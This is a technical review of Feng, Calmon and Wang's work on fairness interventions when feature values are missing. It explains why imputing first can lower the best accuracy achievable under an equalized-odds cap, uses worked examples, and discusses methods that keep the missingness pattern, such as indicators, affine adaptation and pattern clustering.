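# Feng, Calmon and Wang on adapting fairness interventions to missing values

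## Missing data, group fairness and the usual way of combining them

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of machine learning that studies whether predictive systems work equally well for different groups of people. Hospitals, lenders and courts use classifiers, programs that learn from past records to sort new cases into categories, such as patients who will or will not develop heart disease. A classifier can be right most of the time and still make many more mistakes about one group than about another. Researchers have built many algorithms to reduce these gaps, but most are designed for tables with no missing values, and tables of data about people are seldom complete.

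Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, examined how missing data affects fairness. Their paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and overlaps heavily with Raymond Feng's bachelor's thesis at Harvard College, *Adapting Fairness-Intervention Algorithms to Missing Data* (Feng, 2023). In the thesis, Feng uses almost the same abstract but adds the qualification that the new methods beat the usual procedure particularly when the pattern of missing values carries a lot of information about the outcome.

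Haewon Jeong, Wang and Calmon had already asked, in *Fairness without Imputation* (2021), whether it is enough to fill in the missing entries and then apply a fair learning algorithm to the result. They concluded that it is not, and built a special kind of decision tree as a remedy. In the 2023 paper, Wang and Calmon return to the question with Feng and look for a remedy that works with any existing fairness algorithm.

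### Why records have gaps

Money is one cause. Jeong and colleagues point out that low-income patients are more likely to refuse costly medical tests, which leaves more missing values in their records. The PREVENT heart-risk equations, which US guidelines now rely on, need laboratory values. Harris, Bilker and colleagues (2026) report in *The coverage gap in PREVENT* that, among low-income adults in states that had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, 72.6% of the uninsured received the cholesterol monitoring they were due, against 93.7% of the insured. According to *Bias in medical AI*, poorer patients are also more likely to receive care at several institutions with different record systems, so the file a classifier reads may lack tests they have had.

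Other data are missing by design. *Missing Data in SEER-CAHPS*, RTI International's guide to a dataset that links US cancer registries with surveys of Medicare patients, describes a question on whether the respondent was seen for an illness or injury. Anyone who answers no should skip the next question, on how often they got care as soon as they wanted. There is no true value for the resulting blank, and the guide tells analysts not to impute one (fill in an estimate).

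Stigma is a third cause, though the evidence for it is mixed. Feng and colleagues use alcohol as their example and cite *Handling missing data in diaries of alcohol consumption* (Longford, Ely and colleagues, 2000), which studied a British birth cohort. A later paper by the same researchers, *Improving methods of estimating alcohol consumption* (Ely, Hardy and colleagues, 2001), compared three ways of asking that cohort about drinking. People whose answers suggested an alcohol problem were more likely to under-report how much they drank, but failure to complete the diary was unrelated to such problems. By contrast, the Swedish study *Non-response bias and hazardous alcohol use in relation to previous alcohol-related hospitalization* found that people previously hospitalized for alcohol-related illness were twice as likely as others not to respond to a survey, although this barely changed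 the estimated rates of hazardous drinking. Stigma may therefore lead people to give false answers as easily as to give none, and a method that addresses only missing values will not detect the false answers.

Rates of missing data do not always differ by group, so anyone who suspects a difference has to check the dataset at hand. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) examined which of 15,601 intensive-care patients with sepsis had a lactate test, a key blood test for septic shock, on the first day. Black patients were slightly more likely than white patients to have one (odds ratio 1.19), and there was no clear difference for the other minority groups.

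When data are missing more often for some social groups, the missingness can also be related to outcomes. The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Potential Missing Patient Information in SEER Database* describes an analysis of 328,030 US cancer patients. Those with missing data were more likely to be older, rural or poor. They also died sooner. Among breast cancer patients, 63% of those with missing data survived three years, compared with 81% of the rest. The researchers could not determine why the entries were missing, but a missing entry in such a record still gives some information about the patient.

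### Missingness patterns and mechanisms

The missingness pattern of a record is a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each missing feature. Suppose a hospital records each patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking status. A patient who never had a cholesterol test has the pattern (0, 0, 1, 0).

Statisticians distinguish three types of mechanism that produce patterns of missing values. Here $X$ denotes the complete features, $X_{\text{obs}}$ the recorded part, and $M$ the pattern of missing values.

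- Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the pattern has nothing to do with the features, so that $\Pr(M \mid X) = \Pr(M)$. RTI International gives the example of a student who flips a coin to decide whether to complete a course evaluation.
- Data are missing at random (MAR) if the pattern depends only on recorded values, so that $\Pr(M \mid X) = \Pr(M \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, imagines a survey in which men withhold their weight more often than women, whatever that weight is, and everyone states their sex.
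- Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the pattern depends on values that nobody recorded. People with high incomes who decline to state their income are the standard case.

MCAR is the easiest mechanism to handle but, as Fan remarks, real data rarely satisfy it. RTI International's guide suggests testing for interactions between observed variables to tell MAR from MNAR, but no test on observed values can distinguish them in general, because the answer depends on the missing values. A dataset may also mix mechanisms, so the imputation benchmark *Still More Shades of Null* (2024) includes mixtures among its test cases.

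Jeong and colleagues prove that data can be MCAR within every group but not overall, and that the reverse can also happen. As a made-up example of the first case, suppose there are two groups of equal size. In group A, 20% of people have low incomes and a random 10% leave the income question blank. In group B, 80% have low incomes and a random 40% leave it blank. The data are MCAR within each group, but when the groups are pooled, 34% of low earners have a blank against 16% of high earners, so whether income is missing is correlated with income itself. An analyst can treat the pooled data as MAR if each person's group is known, but the data are MNAR without the group label.

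All three definitions cover how the pattern relates to the features. They leave out the outcome that a classifier has to predict, which the argument of Feng and colleagues depends on. In the survey example, whether the second question is blank depends on a recorded answer, so the data are MAR and look harmless by the textbook classification. But if the analyst leaves the first question out of the classifier's inputs, the blank may be the only remaining sign that the respondent had no illness or injury, and a classifier that predicts health could use it.

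### Equalized odds and fairness interventions

Comparing a classifier's performance across groups requires a sensitive attribute, which is a group label such as race or sex. One of many ways to make the comparison is equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016. It requires the classifier's false negative rate and false positive rate to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition being predicted whom the classifier misses, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the classifier flags.

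Consider a classifier for heart disease with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 500 |
| Develop the disease | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, missed | 10 | 15 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% |
| Stay healthy | 900 | 450 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 90 | 45 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 88% |

The accuracies are close and the false positive rates are identical, but the classifier is three times as likely to miss a patient who will fall ill if that patient is in group B. It violates equalized odds by 20 percentage points.

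A fairness intervention is an algorithm that trains or adjusts a classifier so that a chosen gap stays below a limit. In words, it looks for the most accurate classifier among those whose disparity between groups does not exceed a cap. As a formula,

$$\max_{h}\ \Pr[h(X)=Y] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Disc}(h)\le \varepsilon ,$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $Y$ the true outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), and $\varepsilon$ the cap. For equalized odds with two groups, labelled $S=0$ and $S=1$, one common choice of disparity is the larger of the two gaps:

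$$\mathrm{Disc}(h)=\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Bigl|\Pr[h(X)=1\mid Y=y,S=0]-\Pr[h(X)=1\mid Y=y,S=1]\Bigr| .$$

The $y=1$ term is the gap in false negative rates, and the $y=0$ term is the gap in false positive rates. In the example, $\mathrm{Disc}(h)$ is 0.20, so a cap of 0.05 rules out this classifier.

Some interventions penalise or constrain disparity during training, while others change the scores or cut-offs of a finished classifier. Suppose an intervention of the second kind lowers the cut-off for group B, so that the classifier misses 6 patients there instead of 15 but wrongly flags 63 healthy people instead of 45. The false negative rate in group B drops to 12% and the false positive rate rises to 14%, which brings both gaps between the groups under five percentage points. Accuracy in group B falls from 88% to about 86%. A tighter cap on disparity usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and researchers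 compare methods by their fairness-accuracy curves, which show the best accuracy at each level of disparity.

### Which data are missing

The formula uses features, group labels and outcomes, any of which can be missing. Feng and colleagues deal with missing features. Missing group labels and missing outcomes are studied in separate literatures, and a remedy for one of these three problems does not carry over to another.

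Group labels are often missing because of the law. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) recalls that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders' ability to collect demographic data, to guard against deliberate discrimination. Regulators then had trouble measuring discrimination. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau looked for racial disparities in car loans by imputing borrowers' race from their names and places of residence. Imputation there means guessing a person's group, and the worry is that wrong guesses distort the measured gap. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that rerunning a fairness audit with a different random seed can be enough to change its recommendation, and that readers who aren't told how often this happens will overestimate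 the effect of the missing labels.

Outcomes can be missing because past decisions determined who could have one. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Sharma argues in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Missing Data Problem* that if the bank ignores this kind of gap, any fairness guarantee fails once the classifier is in use. Recording which features are blank would not help, because the rejected applicants are not in the training table.

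Missing feature values must also be marked as missing. For example, US agencies can see the health-care use of people on public insurance, but not of people with private insurance. If a database stores a zero for the privately insured, the zero looks like a real value and the missingness pattern doesn't record the gap.

### Impute-then-classify

Most fairness interventions cannot accept missing values because the classifiers they rely on need a number for every feature. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results, which it cannot do if a value is missing. Neural networks have the same difficulty. Some decision-tree methods, including XGBoost, can handle missing values directly. But XGBoost needs a smooth objective that it can differentiate twice, and as Jeong and colleagues explain, most measures of group fairness are not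 smooth, so adding a fairness constraint to it is awkward.

An analyst could delete every incomplete record, but this can exclude most patients. In one large health system that Harris and colleagues discuss, only 31% of eligible patients had complete data. Deletion also changes the makeup of the sample, and the cancer study that The ASCO Post describes found that this can make survival look better than it is.

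So the usual choice is to impute. In impute-then-classify, the analyst fills in every gap first and trains the classifier on the completed table. Take the patient from before, aged 52, with a blood pressure of 138, no cholesterol test and no history of smoking:

1. The record starts as (52, 138, blank, 0), with the missingness pattern (0, 0, 1, 0).
2. The analyst averages the cholesterol values that the training data do contain. Say the average is 200.
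3. The record becomes (52, 138, 200, 0), and the analyst discards the pattern.
4. The fairness intervention receives the completed records, along with outcomes and group labels, and produces a classifier that meets the cap.
5. When a new patient arrives with a gap, the hospital fills it with the same 200 and runs the classifier.

Filling in the average is the simplest form of imputation. A regression on age and blood pressure might predict 214 instead, and Fan notes that better imputation can make the resulting classifier more accurate. A cruder method is common in medicine, where, according to Pradhan and colleagues, developers often insert a normal value on the assumption that a test nobody ordered would have come back normal. The same article cites a 2017 review of 107 risk-prediction tools built on health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data.

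The procedure is convenient because any imputation method can be combined with any fairness intervention. However, it goes against the advice about questions that respondents were right to skip, since it gives a person who needed no care an average waiting time for it. It can also make the records of different people identical. For example, a second patient of 52 might have the same blood pressure and no history of smoking, but have taken the test and scored exactly 200. After step 3 the two patients' records are the same, so the classifier has to treat them alike, even if people without a test fall ill twice as often as people with one. Feng and colleagues prove that this loss of information can lower the best accuracy that any classifier can reach under a given fairness cap.

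## How filling in missing values can harm fairness and accuracy

Imputation can do harm, for example when it makes two patients' records identical. Jeong and colleagues had earlier proved that it carries three risks for fairness. The imputed values can be less accurate for one group, the people who use a classifier may impute differently from those who trained it, and no single imputation method suits every kind of classifier.

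### Three risks of imputing first

In the US High School Longitudinal Study, one of the datasets in Jeong and colleagues' paper, the education of a student's secondary caregiver is missing for 51% of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students and for 36% of white and Asian students. When groups differ in their averages as well as in how much is missing, a single imputed value will usually fit one group better than the other. Jeong and colleagues work out the difference for the simplest case, in which the data are MCAR within each group and nothing else about the person is available. The best an imputer can do is to fill every gap with the same constant, and the two groups' mean squared errors then differ by

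$$\bigl|(p_1-p_0)(m_1-m_0)^2+V_0-V_1\bigr| ,$$

where $p_s$ is the share of all missing entries that belong to group $s$, and $m_s$ and $V_s$ are the mean and variance of the feature in that group.

Suppose 70% of the missing entries belong to a group with mean 10 and 30% to a group with mean 6, and the variances are equal. The best constant is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. This is 1.2 from the first group's mean and 2.8 from the second's, so it adds 1.44 to the first group's squared error and 7.84 to the second's. The difference is 6.4, which matches the formula (0.4 × 16).

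The group with fewer missing entries is worse off here because 8.8 is the average of the missing entries. An analyst can't compute that average, so in practice they use the average of the observed entries. If the two groups are of equal size, with 35% and 15% of their values missing, that average is about 7.7. The squared distance from 7.7 to each group's mean then adds 5.1 to the first group's error and 3.0 to the second's, so the group with more missing data is worse off. Imputing each group's own average would remove this part of the gap, and Jeong and colleagues suggest doing so where treating the groups differently is legal and ethical. A gap in imputation error also does not always lead to a gap in predictions, since the classifier may give the feature little weight.

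The second risk arises when a classifier leaves the hands of its developers. A hospital that buys one may not know which values the developers imputed, and the developers may be unwilling to publish even an average, because it can reveal private information about the training data. The hospital then estimates its own. Jeong and colleagues prove that this can increase disparity by at most

$$K\sum_s p_s\,D_s ,$$

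where $K$ is the largest possible loss on one person, $p_s$ now stands for the probability that the feature is missing in group $s$, and $D_s$ measures how far the imputed records in training differ from those in use, from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). With 30% and 10% missing, a difference of 0.1 in both groups and a maximum loss of 1, the extra disparity cannot exceed 0.04.

That is an upper bound, and most mismatches will do less damage, but Jeong and colleagues give an example that reaches it. In their example, nobody has the condition and one feature is missing for everyone. The developers impute 0 and train a classifier that flags people with a value of at least 0.5, so it flags nobody and is always right. The user's imputation method fills in 1 for everyone in one group and 0 for everyone in the other, so the same classifier wrongly flags everyone in the first group and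 nobody in the second.

The third theorem is that no imputation method guarantees a fair and accurate result for every class of models an analyst might train afterwards. Its proof is weaker than the statement suggests, because it relies on a class of models that would fail even with complete data. In the proof's example, everyone in group A is positive and has a first feature of 0, everyone in group B is negative and has a first feature of 1, and the second feature is missing for all. A model that flags high values of the second feature can be perfect if the imputer fills in 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The other class of models uses only the first feature and can only flag high values, but the positives have low ones. The only models in this class that meet the fairness limit are wrong about everyone, and imputation cannot help because it does not change the first feature.

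The two classes of models do conflict if the second flags low values of the second feature instead. It then needs 0 for group A and 1 for group B, the opposite of what the first class needs. Jeong and colleagues' experiments also hint at this problem in practice. On census data, one fairness intervention did clearly better with mean imputation, while another did slightly better with imputation from the most similar records.

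Jeong and colleagues' remedy, Fair MIP Forest, avoids imputation. It is a set of decision trees that vote on each case. Wherever a tree splits the records on a feature, training also determines whether records missing that feature go left or right, and a split can also separate missing from recorded values. A solver looks for the trees that minimise classification errors plus a penalty for disparity, which is slow. Jeong and colleagues stop it after 60 seconds per tree, so a forest of 30 takes about half an hour, and they cite an earlier method that needed more than 15,000 seconds for one fair tree. In their tests, the forest was more accurate than the alternatives on court records, roughly tied with the best of them on census data, and more accurate on school records except at the smallest disparities. Feng and colleagues describe the long computing time as a drawback, and the method also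 works only with decision trees.

### The theorem of Feng and colleagues

The three risks leave open whether a better imputation method, or a more flexible classifier, could always repair the damage. Feng and colleagues prove that in some cases neither can. Their theorem measures how informative the missingness pattern $M$ is about the label $Y$ by mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

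$$I(M;Y)=\sum_{m}\sum_{y}\Pr(m,y)\,\log\frac{\Pr(m,y)}{\Pr(m)\Pr(y)} .$$

It is zero when the two are independent. Let $F_\varepsilon(P)$ be the best accuracy that any classifier can reach on data with distribution $P$ when its violation of equalized odds may not exceed $\varepsilon$. The theorem states that for any $\varepsilon$ and any $a$ below one third, there is a distribution with a single discrete feature $X$ for which

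$$I(M;Y)=g(a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{f}F_\varepsilon(P_{S,\hat X,Y})\ \le\ F_\varepsilon(P_{S,X,Y})-a .$$

Here $S$ is the group, $\hat X$ is the feature after imputation by the method $f$, and $g(a)=-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)$ is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event of probability $a$. The supremum means that the result covers even the best possible imputation method, so the analyst loses at least $a$ in accuracy with any method.

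The proof constructs such a distribution. The feature is 0 or 1, and it is missing exactly when the label is positive. Negative cases are split evenly between the two values. With positive rates of 30% and 10% in two groups of equal size, the population looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, feature missing | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Negative, feature is 0 | 35% | 45% | 40% |
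| Negative, feature is 1 | 35% | 45% | 40% |

The third probability listed in the proof has a misprint, with $Y=1$ where it should have $Y=0$. As printed, some positive cases would have a recorded value, which contradicts the construction.

Before the missing values are filled in, a classifier that flags every record with a blank is right about everyone in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly.

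Suppose the analyst fills in the missing values with 0. Of every 100 people, 60 then have the value 0, and 20 of these are positive. A classifier that flags all 60 catches every positive case but wrongly flags 40 people, so its accuracy is 60%. Flagging no one gives 80%, the highest accuracy possible with the values filled in this way. Filling in 1 leads to the same result by symmetry. Choosing between 0 and 1 at random doesn't help either, because each value still has 40 negatives and at most 20 positives. More training data wouldn't raise the limit, because these proportions would stay the same.

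The classifier that rejects everyone satisfies equalized odds perfectly, because its false negative rate is 100% in both groups and its false positive rate is 0% in both. A fairness audit that checked only equalized odds would therefore miss the fall in accuracy, which is 30 percentage points in group A and 10 in group B.

The overall loss is 20 points, which equals the share of positives, $a=0.2$. The feature is missing exactly when the label is positive, so knowing whether it is missing determines the label, and the mutual information between missingness and the label is $g(0.2)$, or about 0.72 bits.

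Rejecting everyone is best as long as the positives, $a$, are fewer than the negatives who share the imputed value, $(1-a)/2$. This holds exactly when $a<1/3$, which is where the condition on $a$ comes from. If 40% of people were positive, only 30% would be negatives with the imputed value. Classifying everyone with that value as positive would then be better, with an accuracy of 70%. Imputation would still lower accuracy by 30 points, but rejecting everyone would lower it by 40.

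### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that a distribution with this loss exists. It does not estimate how common such distributions are or how much accuracy an analyst should expect to lose on a real dataset.

The proof also depends on the feature having only two values. If the negatives were spread evenly over ten values, those with any given value would make up 8% of the population. An analyst could fill the gaps with one of these values and use a classifier that flags everyone who has it. The classifier would catch every positive case, wrongly flag 8% of people and be 92% accurate. With a hundred values, it would be 99.2% accurate.

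The result is also limited by how Feng and colleagues define imputation, which is filling a gap with one of the feature's existing values. If the analyst instead writes 2 for every missing entry, a classifier can still tell which entries were missing. Even filling in the average would work in this example, because the recorded zeros and ones average 0.5, a value that no complete record has. A decision tree can isolate 0.5 with two splits, though a linear classifier cannot, since 0.5 lies between 0 and 1. So the loss that Feng and colleagues call unavoidable under impute-then-classify is unavoidable only when gaps are filled with existing values. For categorical features, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, describe treating "missing" as its own category as often the most effective approach, and an analyst who does this with a yes-or-no feature avoids the problem.

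Imputation causes a loss only when the missingness pattern contains information about the label that the completed record lacks. The pattern and the label can therefore have high mutual information without any loss. In the survey with the skipped question, an analyst who keeps the first answer loses nothing by imputing the second, because the first answer already shows whether the second was skipped.

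The theorem is about accuracy at a given fairness limit. It does not show that imputation increases the measured disparity, and in the worked example the violation of equalized odds is zero before and after imputation. The abstract is worded more broadly. On the conference website, Feng and colleagues write that training on imputed data "can significantly worsen" the achievable group fairness and average accuracy, while in the conference copy and the preprint they write "can worsen". A loss of up to a third justifies "significantly" for accuracy in the constructed cases, but the proof does not support either wording for equalized odds.

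Imputation can increase disparity in other cases, though. Suppose everyone in group A takes a test, which reads 1 for the ill and 0 for the healthy. In group B, only the healthy take it, and they score 0. A hospital that fills in the missing results with the normal value, 0, can train a classifier that identifies every ill patient in group A and misses every one in group B. A fairness intervention with a strict cap on disparity could then only flag everybody or nobody. Filling in 1 instead would fix the problem, so the example does not prove that all imputation methods cause harm.

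### When a powerful learner needs no better imputation

An earlier theorem seems to contradict the one by Feng and colleagues. In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved that almost any imputation method, followed by a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm, gives the best possible predictions as the training data grow without limit, even for MNAR data. They state the result for numerical outcomes and note that the same argument works for classification.

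The two theorems are compatible because they assume different kinds of features. Le Morvan and colleagues require features with a probability density, which means continuous measurements for which any exact value has probability zero. Suppose cholesterol is measured to unlimited precision and the analyst imputes 200 for every untested patient. No tested patient has a value of exactly 200, so a learner can treat 200 as a code for "missing". With a binary feature, the imputed value is also the real value of many other people.

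The word "almost" excludes methods that make records with different missing features indistinguishable. Suppose an analyst replaces a missing first feature with the second and a missing second feature with the first. Both kinds of incomplete record then have two equal features, so nobody can tell which one was missing. Such methods are rare among all possible imputation methods.

Le Morvan and colleagues do not consider fairness, but the core of their argument extends to it. If the pattern of missing values can be recovered from the completed record, then for any classifier that uses the pattern, there is another that uses only the completed record and makes the same decisions. The two classifiers have the same accuracy and the same error rates in every group, so the best result under a fairness cap is the same with or without the pattern.

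Most real tables lie between the two cases. Laboratories report cholesterol in whole numbers, so some tested patients score exactly 200. But suppose 200 out of 1,000 patients have no test, and 1% of the other 800 score 200. If the missing scores are filled in with 200, then 208 records contain that value and all but 8 belong to untested patients, so very little information is lost. A yes-or-no question about smoking is much closer to the example of Feng and colleagues.

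A model may be unable to use the information that a value was missing, even if the filled-in data retain it. Suppose untested patients have their cholesterol filled in as 200 and fall ill 20% of the time, while tested patients with cholesterol of 199 or 201 fall ill 10% of the time. The best prediction is then 20% at exactly 200 and 10% on either side. Logistic regression with one weight per feature cannot represent this spike, and a more flexible model may need a lot of data to find it. With ten features, there are 1,024 possible patterns of missing values, and each may need its own rule. Le Morvan and colleagues show that better imputation does not solve this problem, because the best prediction function generally has jumps even when each missing value is replaced by its expected value given the rest of the record. They recommend learning the imputation and the prediction together, which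 did better than several two-step procedures in their simulations.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data*, also train an imputer and a classifier together, and they repeat the point that a simple imputer is enough if the classifier is expressive. Their proof that the combined method reaches the best possible result assumes that missingness is independent of both the features and the label. They also design the training so that the network cannot easily rely on cues from missingness. This approach is reasonable when missingness carries no information, but it gives no assurance in the cases that concern Feng and colleagues, where missingness helps predict the outcome.

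### Why adding the pattern back cannot hurt the best result

An analyst who imputes can avoid the problem by also giving the classifier an indicator for each feature that shows whether its value was missing. In the worked example, this brings the best accuracy back from 80% to 100%, because the classifier can flag everyone whose indicator is 1.

A short argument shows that the best achievable result never gets worse. Any classifier of the completed record is also a classifier of the record and the pattern together, one that happens to ignore the pattern. Adding the pattern therefore only enlarges the set of candidates, and

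$$\max_{h:\,\mathrm{Disc}(h)\le\varepsilon}\Pr[h(\hat X,M)=Y]\ \ge\ \max_{h:\,\mathrm{Disc}(h)\le\varepsilon}\Pr[h(\hat X)=Y] .$$

This also holds for linear classifiers, since they can give the indicators a weight of zero. If the classifier can take any form, the pattern restores all the information that imputation removed, because one can use the pattern to erase the imputed values from the completed record. This recovers the original record, but not the true values behind its blanks.

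The guarantee covers only overall accuracy under the cap, so one group can still be worse off. Suppose untested people are mostly ill in a large group and mostly healthy in a small one. The best classifier may flag none of them until it can use the pattern of missing values, and then flag all of them. That change helps the large group and harms the small one as far as the cap allows.

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues also justify indicators with Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. It gives a lower bound on any classifier's error rate, based on how uncertain the label remains once the inputs are known. Adding the missingness pattern to the inputs can only reduce that uncertainty, so the bound falls or stays the same. But a smaller bound doesn't prove that the error itself falls, or even that it doesn't rise, so this argument is weaker than the one about ignoring the pattern.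 The bound can also be too low to be useful. In the worked example, about 0.55 bits of uncertainty remain after imputation. The usual simplified form of the inequality subtracts one bit, which makes the bound negative, so it rules nothing out. The full form gives a bound of about 13%, while the best achievable error is 20%.

Both arguments concern the best possible classifier, which an analyst with a limited sample may not find. Indicators add inputs whose weights must be estimated, which could make a classifier worse in practice. Le Morvan and Varoquaux tested this for prediction without fairness constraints. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets completely at random, then compared several imputation methods and prediction models with and without indicators. Better imputation made less difference when the model was flexible or had access to the indicators. The indicators also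 improved predictions, even though the deletions were random and their pattern contained no information about the outcome. This is likely because an indicator marks which values are imputed, so the model does not have to learn to detect them from a spike at the imputed value.

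## Four methods that keep the missingness pattern

In all four of Feng and colleagues' methods, the analyst first re-encodes the incomplete table so that it has no blanks but still shows where they were, and then runs an existing fairness intervention on the result. The intervention needs no changes, which is the main practical advantage over the purpose-built decision trees of Jeong and colleagues.

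Three of the methods are for linear classifiers such as logistic regression, which flag anyone whose weighted total of features is high enough. Feng and colleagues adapted these methods from *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* by Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), which does not consider fairness. In that paper, the weights of a regression model may depend on which features are missing. The models range from one set of weights for everybody to a separate set for each missingness pattern.

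### Missing indicators

The simplest method replaces every missing value with 0 and adds a missing indicator for each feature. In a linear classifier a zero adds nothing to the total, so the feature drops out and the indicator adds its own coefficient instead. For a feature $x$ with weight $w$, and an indicator $m$ with coefficient $b$, the contribution to the total is

$$w(1-m)x+bm \;=\; w\Bigl[(1-m)x+m\,\frac{b}{w}\Bigr].$$

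The right-hand side is what a classifier without indicators would compute if the analyst had replaced missing values with $b/w$. With a weight of 2 and a coefficient of −3, a recorded value of 4 contributes 8, and a missing value contributes −3, as if it were −1.5. When $w$ is 0, $b/w$ is undefined, but the indicator still works, and the classifier uses only whether the value is missing.

Training sets $w$ and $b$ together, so it picks the fill-in value for its effect on the predictions. In a later paper on the same models, *Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data* (2024), Bertsimas and colleagues analyze an outcome that is proportional to a single feature. The learned value is then the feature's average among the people for whom it is missing, while mean imputation uses the average among everyone else. The first average can't be observed directly, but it can be inferred from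 those people's outcomes. The learned value can also be one that no real record has, such as 2 for the 0-or-1 feature in the example behind Feng and colleagues' theorem.

Adding indicators can double the number of inputs, and the evidence on whether they are worth adding is mixed. In *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, Muller, Scornet and Josse (2026) compared ways of handling missing values in logistic regression. When values were missing completely at random, indicators made mean imputation slightly worse in small training sets, and on 20 real datasets, adding them after imputation often hurt performance. Le Morvan and Varoquaux had found that indicators helped even with random deletions. The results may differ because a flexible model can use an indicator to treat imputed values separately, while logistic regression can only use it to add a fixed amount to its weighted sum.

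### Affinely adaptive classification

A shift is sometimes not enough, because the weights of the other features may need to change too. In a constructed example, a patient's risk score is twice their blood pressure plus their cholesterol, both on a standardised scale, and cholesterol is on average half of blood pressure. For a patient without a cholesterol test, the best estimate of the score is 2.5 times blood pressure, because blood pressure now also stands in for cholesterol. A single weight cannot be 2 for tested patients and 2.5 for untested ones. *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (2026) makes the same point with a two-pattern example. The problem arises even if patients are tested at random.

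Affinely adaptive classification lets the weight of one feature change when another is missing:

$$\text{total}=b_0+\sum_k b_k m_k+\sum_j\Bigl(w_j+\sum_k W_{jk}\,m_k\Bigr)(1-m_j)\,x_j .$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ when the record is complete, and $W_{jk}$ is the correction to that weight when feature $k$ is missing. In the example the correction is 0.5. If every $W_{jk}$ is 0, the model reduces to the method of missing indicators.

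The classifier is still linear in an enlarged set of inputs, so any intervention for linear classifiers can train it. The new inputs are products such as "blood pressure if cholesterol is missing, otherwise 0". If any of ten features can be missing, adding indicators gives 20 inputs and the affine method gives 110. If only three can be missing, the totals are 13 and 40. Many of these inputs are zero in most records, so few people contribute to their weights. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore penalise large weights, varying the penalty with how often each feature is missing.

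The corrections for missing features can only be added together. If a weight rises by 1 when only the first feature is missing and by 1 when only the second is missing, it must rise by 2 when both are missing, even if a lower weight would fit the data better.

### Missing pattern clustering

The third linear method adds no inputs. It divides the records by their missingness patterns and trains a separate fair classifier on each part:

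1. All records start in one cluster.
2. For each feature, the algorithm tries dividing the cluster into records that have the feature and records that lack it. It rules out a division if either part would be smaller than a chosen minimum, or if any group's share of either part would fall outside chosen bounds.
3. For each remaining division, it fits an ordinary linear classifier to each part, with zeros for the missing values, and adds up the two losses.
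4. It makes the division with the lowest total loss if that beats a single classifier for the whole cluster, and then repeats the search within the new clusters.
5. When no division qualifies any more, a fairness intervention trains one classifier per cluster.

Feng and colleagues leave fairness out of the loss in step 3 to save time, since the search may have to try every feature at every division. The comparison in step 4 should use records that the classifiers have not been fitted to. On the fitting data, two classifiers can never do worse than one, because both could have the same weights as the single classifier, so almost any division would pass. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues therefore hold back part of the training data to compute the loss.

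The bounds in step 2 are meant to give each classifier enough people from every group, but they limit only group sizes, not outcomes. A cluster could satisfy them and still contain very few ill patients from one group, so the intervention could not reliably estimate that group's false negative rate.

Bertsimas and colleagues use the same kind of recursive division without the group bounds. In their tests on 63 public datasets, this method was often the worst of the adaptive linear models, while the indicator and affine versions were the best and performed about equally well. On the datasets' real outcomes, plain mean imputation followed by a well-chosen model tied for first. The adaptive methods gained most when Bertsimas and colleagues simulated outcomes or missing values so that missingness mattered a lot.

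### A feature that changes its meaning

Feng and colleagues built a dataset of 2,400 records on which clustering has a clear advantage. It has two features, and 800 of the records lack the second.

| | Second feature recorded | Second feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Records in group 1 | 800 | 200 |
| Records in group 0 | 800 | 600 |
| Average first feature, positive cases | −3 | 3 |
| Average first feature, negative cases | 3 | −3 |

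A low value of the first feature indicates a positive case when the record is complete and a negative case when the record is incomplete. The second feature differs between the groups but carries no information about the outcome.

The distributions that Feng and colleagues list are enough to calculate how well a linear classifier performs. One that flags low values of the first feature correctly classifies 98% of the complete records but only 4% of the incomplete ones, or 67% overall. It misses 21% of the positive cases in group 1 and 42% in group 0, which has three times as many incomplete records.

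An indicator can only move the scores of all the incomplete records up or down together. The best option is to flag all of them or none, and either choice classifies about half of them correctly. Overall accuracy rises to 82%, but flagging all of them leaves a gap of about 22 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates, and flagging none leaves the same gap in false negative rates.

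Two separate classifiers could reach 97% accuracy, and Feng and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy and very little disparity for clustering. They tried two existing interventions. With DispMistreatment, which they set to limit the gap in false negative rates, indicators did better than imputation but much worse than clustering. With FairProjection, which they set to limit gaps in both error rates, indicators did about as well as imputation. Based on the calculation, the likely reason for the difference is that a classifier that flags every incomplete record has almost equal false negative rates, so only a limit on false positives rules it out.

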